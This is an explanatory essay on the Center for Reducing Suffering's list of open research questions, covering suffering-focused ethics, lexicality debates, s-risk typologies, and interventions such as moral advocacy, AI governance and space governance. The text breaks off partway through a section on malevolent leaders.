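# The Center for Reducing Suffering's Open Research Questions

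## What the list is and how it is organised

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a small think tank that looks for ways to prevent severe suffering, and its website lists open research questions on that subject. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded CRS in 2020, according to *Center for Reducing Suffering*, a page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means). Two of the founders' books provide some of the background. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* argues that reducing suffering deserves special priority, and Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* introduces the very bad futures that CRS most wants to avert. CRS has the equivalent of about three full-time staff and gets all its money from individual donors, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

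CRS opens the list with the guiding question of how to use limited resources to alleviate as much suffering as possible. The remaining questions break this one into researchable parts and rely on a few terms.

*Suffering-focused ethics* is the family of moral views that give primary importance to preventing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding describe a simple version in which people's only moral obligation is to reduce suffering as much as they can. The many other versions are usually concerned mainly with severe suffering rather than discomfort. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future should be a top priority, because most sentient beings may live then. *Macrostrategy* is research on which large-scale developments most shape the long-term future, and what people should do now as a result. One candidate is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society at least as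 much as the industrial revolution did.

An *s-risk* is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Kaj Sotala, who studies such risks, gave this definition in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) uses a slightly different definition from an earlier essay, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. An event could meet the first definition but not the second. If the future will probably contain a million times as much suffering as the past, an event that caused a hundred times the past total would qualify on Sotala's definition but amount to only a ten-thousandth of the expected future total. Baumann gives the example of an s-risk that might involve computer simulations so complex that the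 individuals inside them are sentient.

### The values behind the questions

The strategic plan of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) starts from three values. The first is a suffering focus, which makes reducing suffering the primary goal, above all for those who are worst off. The second is antispeciesism, which holds that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it, so wild animals count, and possibly invertebrates and artificial beings too. The third is that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs. Because CRS also expects the vast majority of sentient beings to live in the long-term future, it concludes that it should work mainly on that future. Someone could care equally about all times and still reject this conclusion if they doubted that the future will be so populous, or that anyone now can do much about it.

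A reader who rejects all of this can still use a good part of the list, because many of the questions are about facts or institutional design and mean the same thing whatever the reader's moral views. They include when transformative AI will arrive, whether economic growth will explode or stagnate, what share of people hold suffering-focused views, and which political systems are least likely to produce malevolent leaders.

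Other questions depend on only one of the values. Whether the present is a uniquely influential time matters to anyone who cares about future people, including a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness as well as suffering. Asking how to get political decisions to take account of all sentient beings assumes something close to antispeciesism, but no view on how suffering compares with happiness. Some questions would give a critic of suffering-focused ethics little reason to research them at length, though the critic could still answer them. Examples are which aspects of AI governance matter most from a suffering-focused perspective, and how suffering-focused ethics can avoid becoming a harmful intellectual monoculture.

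The questions about s-risks are harder to classify. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues in *About us* that virtually everyone can agree that such outcomes are worth avoiding. That seems right, and it makes the question of how an s-risk might arise relevant to nearly everyone. But it does not show that preventing s-risks should take priority. Someone who thinks a flourishing future would be enormously valuable may agree that s-risks are terrible and still put all available money into preventing human extinction.

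CRS questions some of its own commitments in the list. It asks why its researchers might be biased in favour of suffering-focused views, and how strong the case for a long-term focus is, all things considered. It does not ask whether suffering really matters equally across species. The questions on animals and artificial minds are about how, when and for whom to advocate. This omission matters because a reader who gave animals and artificial minds much less weight would reach very different conclusions about where most future suffering lies.

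### The three parts

The list has three parts and 95 bullet points. Some bullet points contain two or three questions, and one is a task (to develop and assess ideas about pleasure and value that draw on Epicurus).

| Part | Heading | Bullets | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused ethics (21) | Overview | 2 | Classifying the views, correcting misconceptions |
| | Ethics as being "about problems" | 1 | Whether a coherent theory can hold that nothing outweighs a problem |
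| | Addressing objections, with value lexicality | 8 | Replies to critics; whether some suffering is worse than any amount of milder suffering |
| | Population ethics | 2 | Actions that affect who will exist, and how many |
| | Minimalist axiologies | 3 | Theories on which value lies only in having less of something bad |
| | Descriptive ethics and potential biases | 5 | What people believe about suffering, and what may distort it |
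| Macrostrategy (41) | Long-term focus | 4 | Whether lasting influence is possible and reliably good |
| | The big picture | 9 | Permanent "lock-in", pivotal events, the influence of the present |
| | Transformative artificial intelligence | 6 | Its timing, speed and form |
| | Future suffering and s-risks | 15 | The largest sources of suffering; types and likelihood of s-risk |
| | Incidental s-risks | 3 | Suffering as a side effect of some other goal |
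| | Agential s-risks | 4 | Harm on purpose, for example by carrying out threats |
| Interventions (33) | Moral advocacy | 9 | Widening moral concern |
| | Shaping powerful new technology | 11 | AI safety and AI governance |
| | Reducing malevolence | 6 | Limiting the influence of malevolent people |
| | Better politics | 7 | Institutions and polarisation |

Macrostrategy takes up more than two-fifths of the list, and 22 of its 41 bullets fall under the headings on future suffering and s-risks. The counts are a poor guide to the amount of work involved. The single bullet under "about problems" calls for a complete and coherent moral view, which could easily take a philosopher longer than all six bullets on malevolence.

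The parts are in the order a researcher would reason through them. A researcher needs values to decide which outcomes are worse, then macrostrategy to estimate where the suffering that matters will arise, and can only then choose what to do about it. For example, a researcher who concludes that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild pain will look in macrostrategy for the scenarios with the most extreme suffering, and will have to judge whether it mostly comes about on purpose or as a side effect. If threats between powerful AI systems are the main danger, research on how such systems bargain looks like the best intervention. Moral advocacy looks more promising if the main danger is side effects, because CRS describes the agents behind them as ignorant of the suffering, indifferent to it, or unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

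Some of the ethics questions also depend on macrostrategy. CRS suggests that many moral views would favour work on extreme suffering in practice, even if enough mild pain could be worse in theory, because so much extreme suffering can be expected. It then asks which views have this implication. This question belongs to the ethics part, but answering it requires an estimate of how much extreme suffering will occur, which only macrostrategy could supply.

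In its strategic plan, CRS divides its research into three pillars, with names that partly differ from those in the list: suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and cause prioritisation. Cause prioritisation here means working out practical priorities and turning them into specific recommendations, which covers most of the list's section on interventions and some of its general questions on macrostrategy. S-risks, which the list places under macrostrategy, are a separate pillar in the plan. This difference affects how a newcomer understands CRS, because in the list CRS asks for the main arguments for and against a focus on s-risks, as if the matter were undecided, while in *About us* it calls avoiding them its main priority for the long-term future.

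### The case for an open list, and its cost

CRS does not rank the questions, set deadlines or assign researchers to them, and it says the list is not exhaustive. One reason is that CRS does not expect to do all the work itself. In its strategic plan, CRS describes a larger research project across many academic disciplines and considers it unimportant whether its own staff do the research. It intends to pass the results to interested groups such as effective altruists and animal advocates. The introduction to the list ends with an invitation to get in touch.

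Another reason is uncertainty. CRS argues that nobody knows which path to reducing suffering is best, and that people tend to settle on one too early. As evidence, it describes a psychological study that presented participants with two competing hypotheses. They acknowledged that the less plausible one deserved some weight, but tended to ignore it when making predictions and further inferences. CRS calls this the "most salient hypothesis bias".

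Suppose a forecaster gives one hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and its rival 30%, and an event is 90% likely under the first and 10% likely under the second. The correct forecast for the event is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A forecaster who ignores the rival hypothesis when making the prediction arrives at 0.9, even while accepting that the rival might be true. CRS worries that people who want to reduce suffering will make the same mistake with their favourite scenario. It therefore declares itself agnostic about how best to influence transformative AI, and wants to avoid a narrow focus on, for example, a rapid takeover by a single AI system.

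The study gives CRS a good reason not to ignore unlikely hypotheses, but it is much less clearly a reason not to rank them. The forecaster reaches 0.66 by putting explicit weights on both hypotheses, and rough weights on the research questions might guard against the bias better than no weights. A ranking might still lead readers to treat the top question as the salient hypothesis and forget the rest, but the study did not test this. CRS also states its confidence elsewhere. Its theory of change, updated in December 2025, is a chart of how its activities should lead to less suffering. The chart gives a confidence level, assumptions and reasoning for each connection, but the research questions have nothing comparable.

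A philosophy student with six months to spare could work on objections to value lexicality or on the likelihood of a severe s-risk, but CRS doesn't indicate which would help more. It links some questions to existing work without explaining how far that work settles them. It also lists large questions alongside their components. For example, estimating the likelihood of a severe s-risk requires a view on many of the other macrostrategy questions in the list. CRS leaves whoever takes up a theme to judge which questions are most fruitful and which can wait, and describes this as an ongoing task.

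Some of that sorting happens in conversation. Effective Thesis' *Preventing S-risks*, a guide for students looking for a research topic, recommends coaching and suggests asking CRS or the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the other organisation devoted mainly to s-risks, for help in choosing a question. Unlike CRS, CLR once ranked its questions, giving them priority scores out of ten in its own *Open Research Questions*, which it now marks as out of date.

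### "Decomposing the Core Question"

In *Decomposing the Core Question*, a post CRS published on 6 November 2026, Baumann returns to the guiding question and considers it too broad to answer all at once. Baumann thinks that anyone who wants to make practical progress has to work out which kinds of suffering are most important, where and when that suffering arises, and what people could do that would probably relieve or prevent it. These questions match the list's division into ethics, macrostrategy and interventions almost exactly, and in the same order. The post's wording is clearer, because a newcomer can learn from "where and when" what the field of macrostrategy is supposed to find out.

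The post is best understood as a supplement to the list. CRS points to the post in *About us*, just above its current research areas, but the strategic plan still refers readers to the list for more on research priorities. Baumann's division also keeps the list's order.

CRS has come closer to choosing among questions in *Open Questions on AI and Space*, a separate set it published after Baumann's post. It expects AI and space to be especially important in its near-term work, and it is trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. An earlier version of its *About us* named two areas of research, suffering-focused ethics and practical priorities. CRS has since added a third, on how advanced AI or space expansion could lead to worst-case outcomes. AI already has a large place among the 95 bullets. Space expansion has no heading, and the nearest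 bullet is about how much to worry about s-risks that human civilisation might cause, compared with s-risks from extraterrestrial civilisations that it might fail to prevent.

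## Questions about values and the sources of future suffering

Half of the list's bullets on objections to suffering-focused ethics concern *value lexicality*, the idea that some amount of one thing is worse than any amount of another. A typical lexical view holds that a day of the most extreme suffering is worse than any number of mild headaches. In an introduction to the subject, Knutsson (2016) distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, even the smallest amount of torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. The weak version requires only that some amount of torture, possibly a very large one, be worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Other lexical views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering.

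### The sequence argument

Critics usually attack lexicality with a sequence of small steps. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) sets out a version that starts with one day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius. Ten days at 490 degrees seem worse, because the heat is almost the same and lasts ten times as long. A hundred days at 480 degrees seem worse again. After 45 such steps, the sequence reaches 50 degrees for 10<sup>45</sup> days. If each step makes things worse, the last item must be worse than the first, so enough time spent uncomfortably hot would be worse than a day of burning, which the lexical view denies.

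Knutsson also explains a more general version by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It starts with a series of bads from torture down to mild discomfort, each only marginally milder than the one before, and assumes that some amount of torture is worse than any amount of discomfort. The series must then contain a first bad, B, such that some amount of torture is worse than any amount of B. Some amount of A, the bad just before B, is at least as bad as that torture, so it is also worse than any amount of B. The lexical view therefore implies a lexical gap between two neighbouring bads that hardly differ, which Arrhenius finds implausible.

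Vinding objects that the heat example is about temperature, whereas lexical views are about experience. Someone exposed to 50 degrees for years would eventually feel far worse than uncomfortably hot, so the sequence does not end in mild suffering. This is a good objection to the example, but a critic can build the sequence from felt intensities instead, as the philosopher Toby Ord does in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*.

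A reply in Vinding's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020) goes further. Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. In a sequence running from a stubbed toe to one, two and three seconds of torment, enough stubbed toes are worse than one second, and enough one-second episodes are worse than a two-second episode. Yet no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds. The comparisons can't be chained together because it takes more than three separate seconds of torment to outweigh the three-second episode, and no number of stubbed toes can outweigh that many seconds.

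This shows that a defender does not have to accept a strong lexical gap between any two neighbours. The weak gap that Arrhenius derived remains, between stubbed toes and torment. Few people would mind it there, because the two are so different, but in a sequence of tiny steps it would fall between two nearly identical experiences. Knutsson reports that Wlodek Rabinowicz, who has written with Arrhenius on the problem, is not worried by such a gap. The dispute seems to depend on whether one shares that attitude.

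The Center for Reducing Suffering asks whether the idea of unbearable suffering could help. Vinding thinks it can. On this view, lexicality applies to suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it, and bearability comes in degrees, so there need not be an exact point where suffering becomes unbearable. Arrhenius's proof assumes that we can rank any two amounts of suffering. Knutsson notes that without this assumption, only a weaker gap follows, in which no amount of B is worse than a certain amount of A. The two amounts might be incomparable, which is easier to accept.

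Another response is to deny that mild pains add up without limit. If the first headache counts for 1, the second for 0.99, the third for 0.99² and so on, the total never reaches 100, and a day of torture that counts for 150 is worse than any number of headaches. But the thousandth person's headache then counts for less than a ten-thousandth of the first person's, even though it hurts just as much.

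The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes a view that avoids this dispute. On this view, badness rises so steeply with intensity that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be as bad as the worst suffering. In theory, a large enough amount would still be as bad, so the sequence argument does not undermine the view.

### World destruction and pinpricks

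*Negative utilitarianism*, in its usual form, holds that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. According to the world destruction argument, this means that anyone who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it, since the dead do not suffer. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own view in 1955. Another objection, the pinprick argument, is about trivial suffering. Ord imagines a utopia in which one inhabitant pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. If no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, it would be right to give up nearly all the happiness in that world to prevent the pinprick.

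Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, has a similar problem. It implies that someone should kill everyone in a paradise if slightly happier beings would replace them. This is a fair answer to a traditional utilitarian, but it will not reassure anyone who thinks both theories are wrong about killing.

In *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding (2022) suspects that Ord's pinprick example exploits a bias towards the status quo, because Ord starts with a utopia and asks the reader to wreck it. Vinding would start with an empty world and ask whether to create a blissful population with a single pinprick or one whose members feel no bliss but are perfectly untroubled. Choosing the untroubled population does seem less absurd when put this way, though many people would still choose the blissful one.

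The philosopher Johan Gustafsson poses a harder case, which Vinding discusses in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of bliss and then feels a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else feels nothing good or bad. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pinprick counts for 1 and the torture for 10 billion. A negative utilitarian who adds up suffering must then choose the torture once the population exceeds 10 billion. Vinding points out that a lexical view avoids this conclusion, because it holds that no number of pinpricks is worse than torture. But that view brings back the problem of thresholds, and Gustafsson has a separate example against them.

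Whether an objection applies depends on the view. The first four rows below follow Ord's classification of negative utilitarian views, and the last row covers a pluralist view.

| View | World destruction | Pinprick | Sequence argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only suffering counts | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Any suffering outweighs all happiness | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Some extreme suffering outweighs all happiness | Applies if enough such suffering lies ahead | Does not apply | Applies |
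| Suffering counts more, at a finite rate | Applies if the weighted suffering ahead exceeds the happiness | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Suffering has priority alongside other values, including a ban on killing | Does not apply to the act of killing | Depends on the other values | Applies only if the view includes lexicality |

Pluralist views of this kind are common in suffering-focused ethics. CRS refers to Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld in its list, and Vinding (2020) notes in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* that giving suffering special priority does not imply a strict duty to minimise it. A ban on killing blocks the conclusion that someone should destroy the world, but it leaves open whether an empty world would be *better* than this one. To deny that it would be better, a pluralist has to count something else against the empty world, such as the value of good lives or the frustrated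 wishes of those who die.

### Combining values with forecasts

For anyone who gives suffering a finite weight relative to happiness, whether the future is good depends partly on facts. In a 2020 EA Forum Q&A, Baumann explained this with two ratios he credits to David Althaus, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The *N-ratio* is the weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness. The *E-ratio* is the amount of happiness the person expects in the future relative to suffering.

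A hypothetical forecast of 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering has an E-ratio of 10. Two people who accept this forecast can still disagree about whether the future is good. Someone with an N-ratio of 2 values it at 100 − 2 × 10 = 80 and considers it good, while someone with an N-ratio of 20 values it at 100 − 20 × 10 = −100 and considers it bad. In general, a person considers the future good on balance when the E-ratio is higher than their N-ratio.

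Baumann guesses that differences in values explain more of the disagreement over s-risks than differences in forecasts. He thinks s-risks would probably not be a top priority for someone with his forecasts and the values of William MacAskill, a philosopher and prominent longtermist. He also warns that a single N-ratio leaves things out. Many people think it is acceptable to trade their own pain for their own pleasure but not to impose pain on one person for another's pleasure. A lexical view has no finite N-ratio for the suffering it considers worst. Such views may be fairly common. In an informal survey of 99 people that Vinding cites, about 45% would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

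A donor deciding what to fund also needs to know how much each project would change. Suppose our two people can each pay for a project that adds 1 unit of expected happiness, or for one that prevents some suffering. If the second project prevents 0.2 units of suffering, it is worth 0.4 units of happiness to the person with an N-ratio of 2 and 4 units to the person with an N-ratio of 20, so they choose differently. If it prevents 1 unit, both should fund it. If it prevents only 0.01 units, both should fund the happiness project, including the person who thinks the future is bad overall. Baumann accepts that s-risks may prove too unlikely or too distant for anyone to affect now, though he does not currently believe this.

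### How s-risks might arise

One question on the list is whether most expected suffering will come from side effects or from deliberate harm. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) describes scenarios of both kinds. In an *incidental s-risk*, suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to reach some other goal. For example, an advanced AI system might run huge numbers of simulations to learn about human psychology, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer. Factory farming also causes suffering as a by-product, but Baumann does not count it as an s-risk because its scale is not astronomical.

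In an *agential s-risk*, an agent wants to cause harm. The motive might be sadism, hatred, revenge or the wish to carry out a threat. For example, a regime that wins a war between planets might punish the defeated population, along with vast numbers of artificial copies of its members, for generations. Motives like these have already produced many atrocities, and Baumann worries that new technology could greatly multiply the harm they cause.

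The typology also has a third category, *natural s-risks*, which has no heading in the list. An example is wild animal suffering on many planets. Baumann considers these risks less worrying because there is no sign of animal life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If humans took wild animals to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental. The question in the list remains open, because Baumann does not estimate how likely the categories are and warns that all his examples together might cover only a small fraction of s-risks.

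### Whether the worst cases dominate

A related question on the list is whether most future suffering lies in the worst outcomes. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann suggests measuring this by the share of expected suffering that lies in, say, the worst 1% of possible futures, or by the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few futures contain nearly all of it.

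Baumann thinks it plausible to model future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful actors cooperate and what they value. This produces a lognormal distribution, whose parameter σ determines how unequal it is. Baumann gives the Gini coefficients for σ = 1 and σ = 2, and the other figures below follow from the same distribution.

| σ | Gini coefficient | Share in worst 1% of futures | Share in worst 10% of futures |
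|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 96% |

At σ = 2, the worst cases meet one of Baumann's suggested tests for dominance (a Gini coefficient of at least 0.75) but not another (more than half of all suffering in the worst 1%). Nobody knows what σ is, so he looks for evidence in other areas. Deaths in war and damage from natural disasters are concentrated in the worst events, but it is unclear whether the worst crimes do most of the harm from crime. Human-caused suffering today also has several large sources, including factory farming, industrial fishing and insect farming. He concludes that the case for focusing on extreme outcomes has only moderate support, and suggests giving a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. On the EA Forum, Baumann called the question open because his analysis had not produced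 a clear conclusion.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding replies by considering what would follow if the distribution were very unequal. A *fat-tailed* distribution is one in which extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. Vinding argues that the tail can still contain many different things. For example, in one large collection of American English texts, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of all the words used. Similarly, someone trying to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would not have a narrow focus.

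To see how this affects priorities, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios and the worst 100 contain 75% of expected suffering, divided equally among them. Each of the 100 accounts for 0.75% of the total, so a project that prevents a tenth of the suffering in one of them reduces the total by 0.075%. A broad measure that reduces suffering by only 0.1% in every scenario does more, and three-quarters of its benefit comes from the worst 100. So even if most of the suffering lies in the worst cases, working on one scenario at a time could be a poor way to reduce it. The example doesn't show that any real measure is this broad, and Vinding claims only that a broad strategy could be more effective.

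### Suffering caused by alien civilisations

Both essays are mainly about how bad the future might be. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, Vinding and Baumann add that humanity might also prevent astronomical suffering by stopping alien civilisations from causing it. The distribution of humanity's possible effects has two tails, one where it causes a great deal of suffering and one where it prevents a great deal. Vinding and Baumann expect the first tail to be larger.

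One simple model assumes N civilisations that together cause an amount S of suffering. If nothing sets humanity apart from the rest, its expected share is S/N. This average gives little information about the range of possible effects. By analogy, the average person adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but some people reduce it through advocacy.

The argument depends heavily on whether there are aliens within reach. Vinding and Baumann quote an estimate by Lukas Finnveden based on the *self-indication assumption*, which treats one's own existence as evidence that many observers exist. On this estimate, other civilisations will already have colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time Earth's descendants arrive. If humanity did not colonise the remaining 5%, other civilisations would eventually take about 70% of it, and the rest would stay empty.

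Human expansion would therefore replace aliens in about 3.5% of the reachable universe and fill another 1.5% that would otherwise be empty. This would reduce total suffering only if humans caused less than 70% (3.5/5) as much suffering per unit of space as the aliens they replaced, so humans who caused as much as the aliens would increase it. The calculation also assumes that large-scale space colonisation is feasible and that humanity has no other effect on what aliens do.

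Vinding and Baumann tentatively conclude that improving humanity's values and its ability to cooperate is safer than making expansion more likely. Better values would reduce the suffering that humans cause and make it more likely that humans would be an improvement on the aliens they displace. They would also help if humanity turned out to be alone, so this recommendation depends little on the speculative figures, unlike the case for preventing human extinction to keep aliens out, which depends on them almost entirely. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which begins a later series of posts, raises the possibility of a similar shift, from ensuring that humanity survives to ensuring that any space-faring civilisation it creates has well-aligned AI.

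### The charge of Pascal's mugging

Because these scenarios are so speculative, a critic may suspect that working on s-risks is the same kind of mistake as falling for a *Pascal's mugging*. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite sum in return. However unlikely the stranger is to be honest, multiplying the probability by the payoff seems to make handing over the money a good bet.

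The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that astronomical suffering could arise in many independent ways, and that cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. It adds that technology keeps creating new ways to cause harm, and that future populations could be enormous.

The point about many pathways helps only if the individual probabilities are not too small. Ten independent pathways with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of almost 10%. Ten at one in a billion each give about one in 100 million, which a critic could still dismiss. The pathways also share causes. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, Baumann gives the spread of suffering to other planets as an example of how a dystopia could become an s-risk. If space settlement never happens, many of the pathways become much less likely at once.

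Historical precedent is better evidence than the point about population because it shows that the motives and incentives are real. The point about population mostly raises the stakes, and a Pascal's mugging is tempting because the stakes are high.

CRS doesn't give even a rough range for the probability of an s-risk. It says that nobody can calculate the precise probability, and concludes that treating it as low enough to ignore would be unreasonable. A range would have been useful, because even a small probability can justify action. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. If CRS could defend a higher figure for s-risks, and show that its work changes the odds by a comparable amount, the comparison with Pascal's mugging would be much weaker. The career advice organisation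 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself, but adds that so few people study them that it is hard to know. Baumann himself still lists as an open question whether some of the more speculative scenarios come close to a Pascal's mugging.

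## Questions about what to do: moral concern, technology, malevolent leaders and politics

One question on the CRS list is whether people trying to reduce s-risks should focus on specific interventions or on broad *risk factors*. A risk factor is a condition that makes many s-risks more likely, just as smoking makes many diseases more likely. Severe conflict is one risk factor, and CRS adds that political polarisation tends to make conflict worse.

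A specific intervention has a mechanism that researchers can describe and test. For example, they might find a way to stop AI systems from carrying out threats against each other. But this would do nothing about indifference, or about dangers nobody has thought of yet. Work on risk factors could help with all of these, though its effect on suffering would be less direct and less certain.

Teo Ajantaival, in an essay that CRS lists in *Why Donate to the Center for Reducing Suffering?*, expects risk factors to compound, so that the worst futures are those where several coincide. Ajantaival concludes that it is better to keep every factor at a fairly safe level than to try to eliminate one. This conclusion needs an extra assumption about costs. For example, if the risk equals the level of conflict multiplied by the level of malevolence among leaders, and both levels are 4, the risk is 16. Lowering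 both by one step gives 3 × 3 = 9, while lowering one by two steps gives 2 × 4 = 8. If all steps cost the same, it is better to concentrate on one factor. If the second step costs twice as much as the first, the same money lowers a single factor only to 2.5, for a risk of 10, and it is better to lower both. Rising costs seem plausible, since people usually take the easiest measures first, but the essay does not estimate them.

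### Moral advocacy

*Moral circle expansion* means extending moral concern to beings that most people now leave out, such as farmed and wild animals or sentient AI. It should reduce suffering by changing what powerful people and institutions want, which matters most for incidental s-risks. Suppose a method that causes no suffering costs 5% more than one that does. Raising the extra amount decision-makers will pay from 1% to 3% changes nothing, but raising it to 6% prevents all the suffering. A law can bring about the switch even if not everyone is persuaded. The Center's *Reducing Suffering: An Institutional Approach* gives another reason to target institutions. It argues that laws, markets and research norms shape people's values as well as express them.

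AI gives advocates a reason to act soon. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could preserve today's moral blind spots, even permanently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also concludes that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

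The main open question is how to make better values last. Suppose a campaign wins over 10% of the population, and 5% of the remaining gain disappears each year. About 6% of the population would still hold the new values after ten years, but less than 1% after fifty. If AI locked in society's values within the decade, most of the gain would become permanent. Otherwise the campaign would do little for the distant future, however much it helped in the meantime. The best answer so far is to build concern for suffering into institutions, but a later government could repeal the laws that do this. CRS also suggests making such concern common knowledge, because people who care about suffering may keep quiet if they don't know that others care.

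Advocacy could also backfire. In *The Case for Being Nonpartisan*, CRS warns that a cause caught up in a culture war invites backlash and loses potential supporters. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) may be an early example of such backlash. It warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Hendrycks is attacking the hope for happy AIs, not the wish to prevent suffering, but a hostile public might not make that distinction. Wider moral concern also gives blackmailers more leverage, since a threat to torture simulated minds only works on an agent that cares about them.

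Another danger is speaking up for artificial minds too early, when the cause might look absurd or divert concern from animals that certainly suffer. In its list, CRS asks whether it is time to speak up. In a more recent post, *The AI Welfare Question*, CRS recalls that Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he claimed publicly that its chatbot had become sentient. CRS reports that less than four years later, people increasingly take the subject seriously. As an example, it cites *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024), which argues that uncertainty about AI's moral status is already a policy issue. The risk of ridicule has therefore shrunk, but CRS also notes that many people who accept some concern for AI welfare think rights for current or near-future systems go too far. Research on which systems could suffer seems a safer start than a campaign for rights.

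### AI and space

Good decisions about AI could reduce suffering by limiting conflict between AI systems, restricting how people use them and preventing the creation of minds that suffer. The list includes technical work on such conflict, as well as *AI governance*, meaning the norms, institutions and regulations that shape AI development. CRS asks which aspects of governance matter most from a suffering-focused perspective.

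*The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, a CRS essay, offers a method for answering this question. Researchers would compare areas such as warfare, animal welfare and AI welfare by importance, tractability and neglectedness, then check whether existing proposals, such as better monitoring of AI systems, would also reduce suffering. A rule against using AI to design bioweapons, for instance, might do nothing for farmed animals. The essay does not rank the areas, so the question on the list remains unanswered. In its work on animals, CRS thinks governance could help protect them, but that people will also have to learn to control the goals of AI systems and decide what those goals should be.

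CRS also asks how to avoid an AI arms race and encourage a cooperative mindset. In a simple game, two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. Each scores 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush, while a developer who rushes alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 1. Rushing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both rush and both do worse than if they had been careful. If a more cooperative mindset led them to value winning alone at only 2.5, each would be careful if it expected the rival to be, but would still rush if it expected the rival to rush. Developers would therefore need a way to check on each other as well as cooperative values.

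CRS also asks whether technology is easier to steer than society. A few companies build the most powerful AI systems, so advocates have fewer people to persuade than in a campaign to change public opinion. But CRS points out that economic, social and political forces shape the effects of any technology. The two approaches also overlap, because regulating AI requires political support, and winning that support is a form of social change.

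As of late 2026, some of the AI questions have partial answers. CRS asks whether transformative AI will be a single superintelligent agent or a large number of task-specific systems. The strongest systems so far fit neither description, because several competing companies build general-purpose models and users run many copies of them as agents. The arms race that CRS hoped to avoid is at least partly under way, so the practical question is now how to limit it. It also looks much less doubtful that transformative AI will arrive at all. It is still unclear whether one developer will eventually pull far ahead of the rest, or which rules would do most to prevent suffering.

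Besides hoping to hire researchers, CRS plans to start a working group, the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange, in January 2027, and has launched an essay contest on how space governance could help reduce suffering. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, works on some of the same topics. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) aimed to raise $3.9 million for work that included AI-enabled coups, digital rights and space governance. CRS can probably add most on questions about suffering that better-funded groups leave aside.

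Space settlement is worrying partly because so many colonies could go wrong. *jordanstone's quick takes* points out that a galactic civilisation might have thousands of independent colonies, any one of which could create trillions of suffering digital minds. If each of 1,000 colonies has an independent 0.5% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99%. To keep the overall chance below 10%, each colony's chance would have to be below about 1 in 9,500. Enforcing such a standard would be hard when messages take years to arrive.

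Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks space settlement is more likely to increase total suffering than to decrease it, but recommends compromising rather than opposing it. Many people care a great deal about humanity's spread into space, and those who want to reduce suffering would probably lose a fight against it, so he suggests they accept it in exchange for stronger safeguards. However, it is unclear what such a small group could offer to make others agree to burdensome safeguards.

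### Malevolent leaders

Cruel people can do far more damage when they hold power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four personality traits that psychologists call the *Dark Tetrad*:

- *Machiavellianism*: manipulating and deceiving others for personal gain
- *Narcissism*: an inflated sense of importance and a need for admiration
- *Psychopathy*: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt
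- *Sadism*: pleasure in other people's suffering

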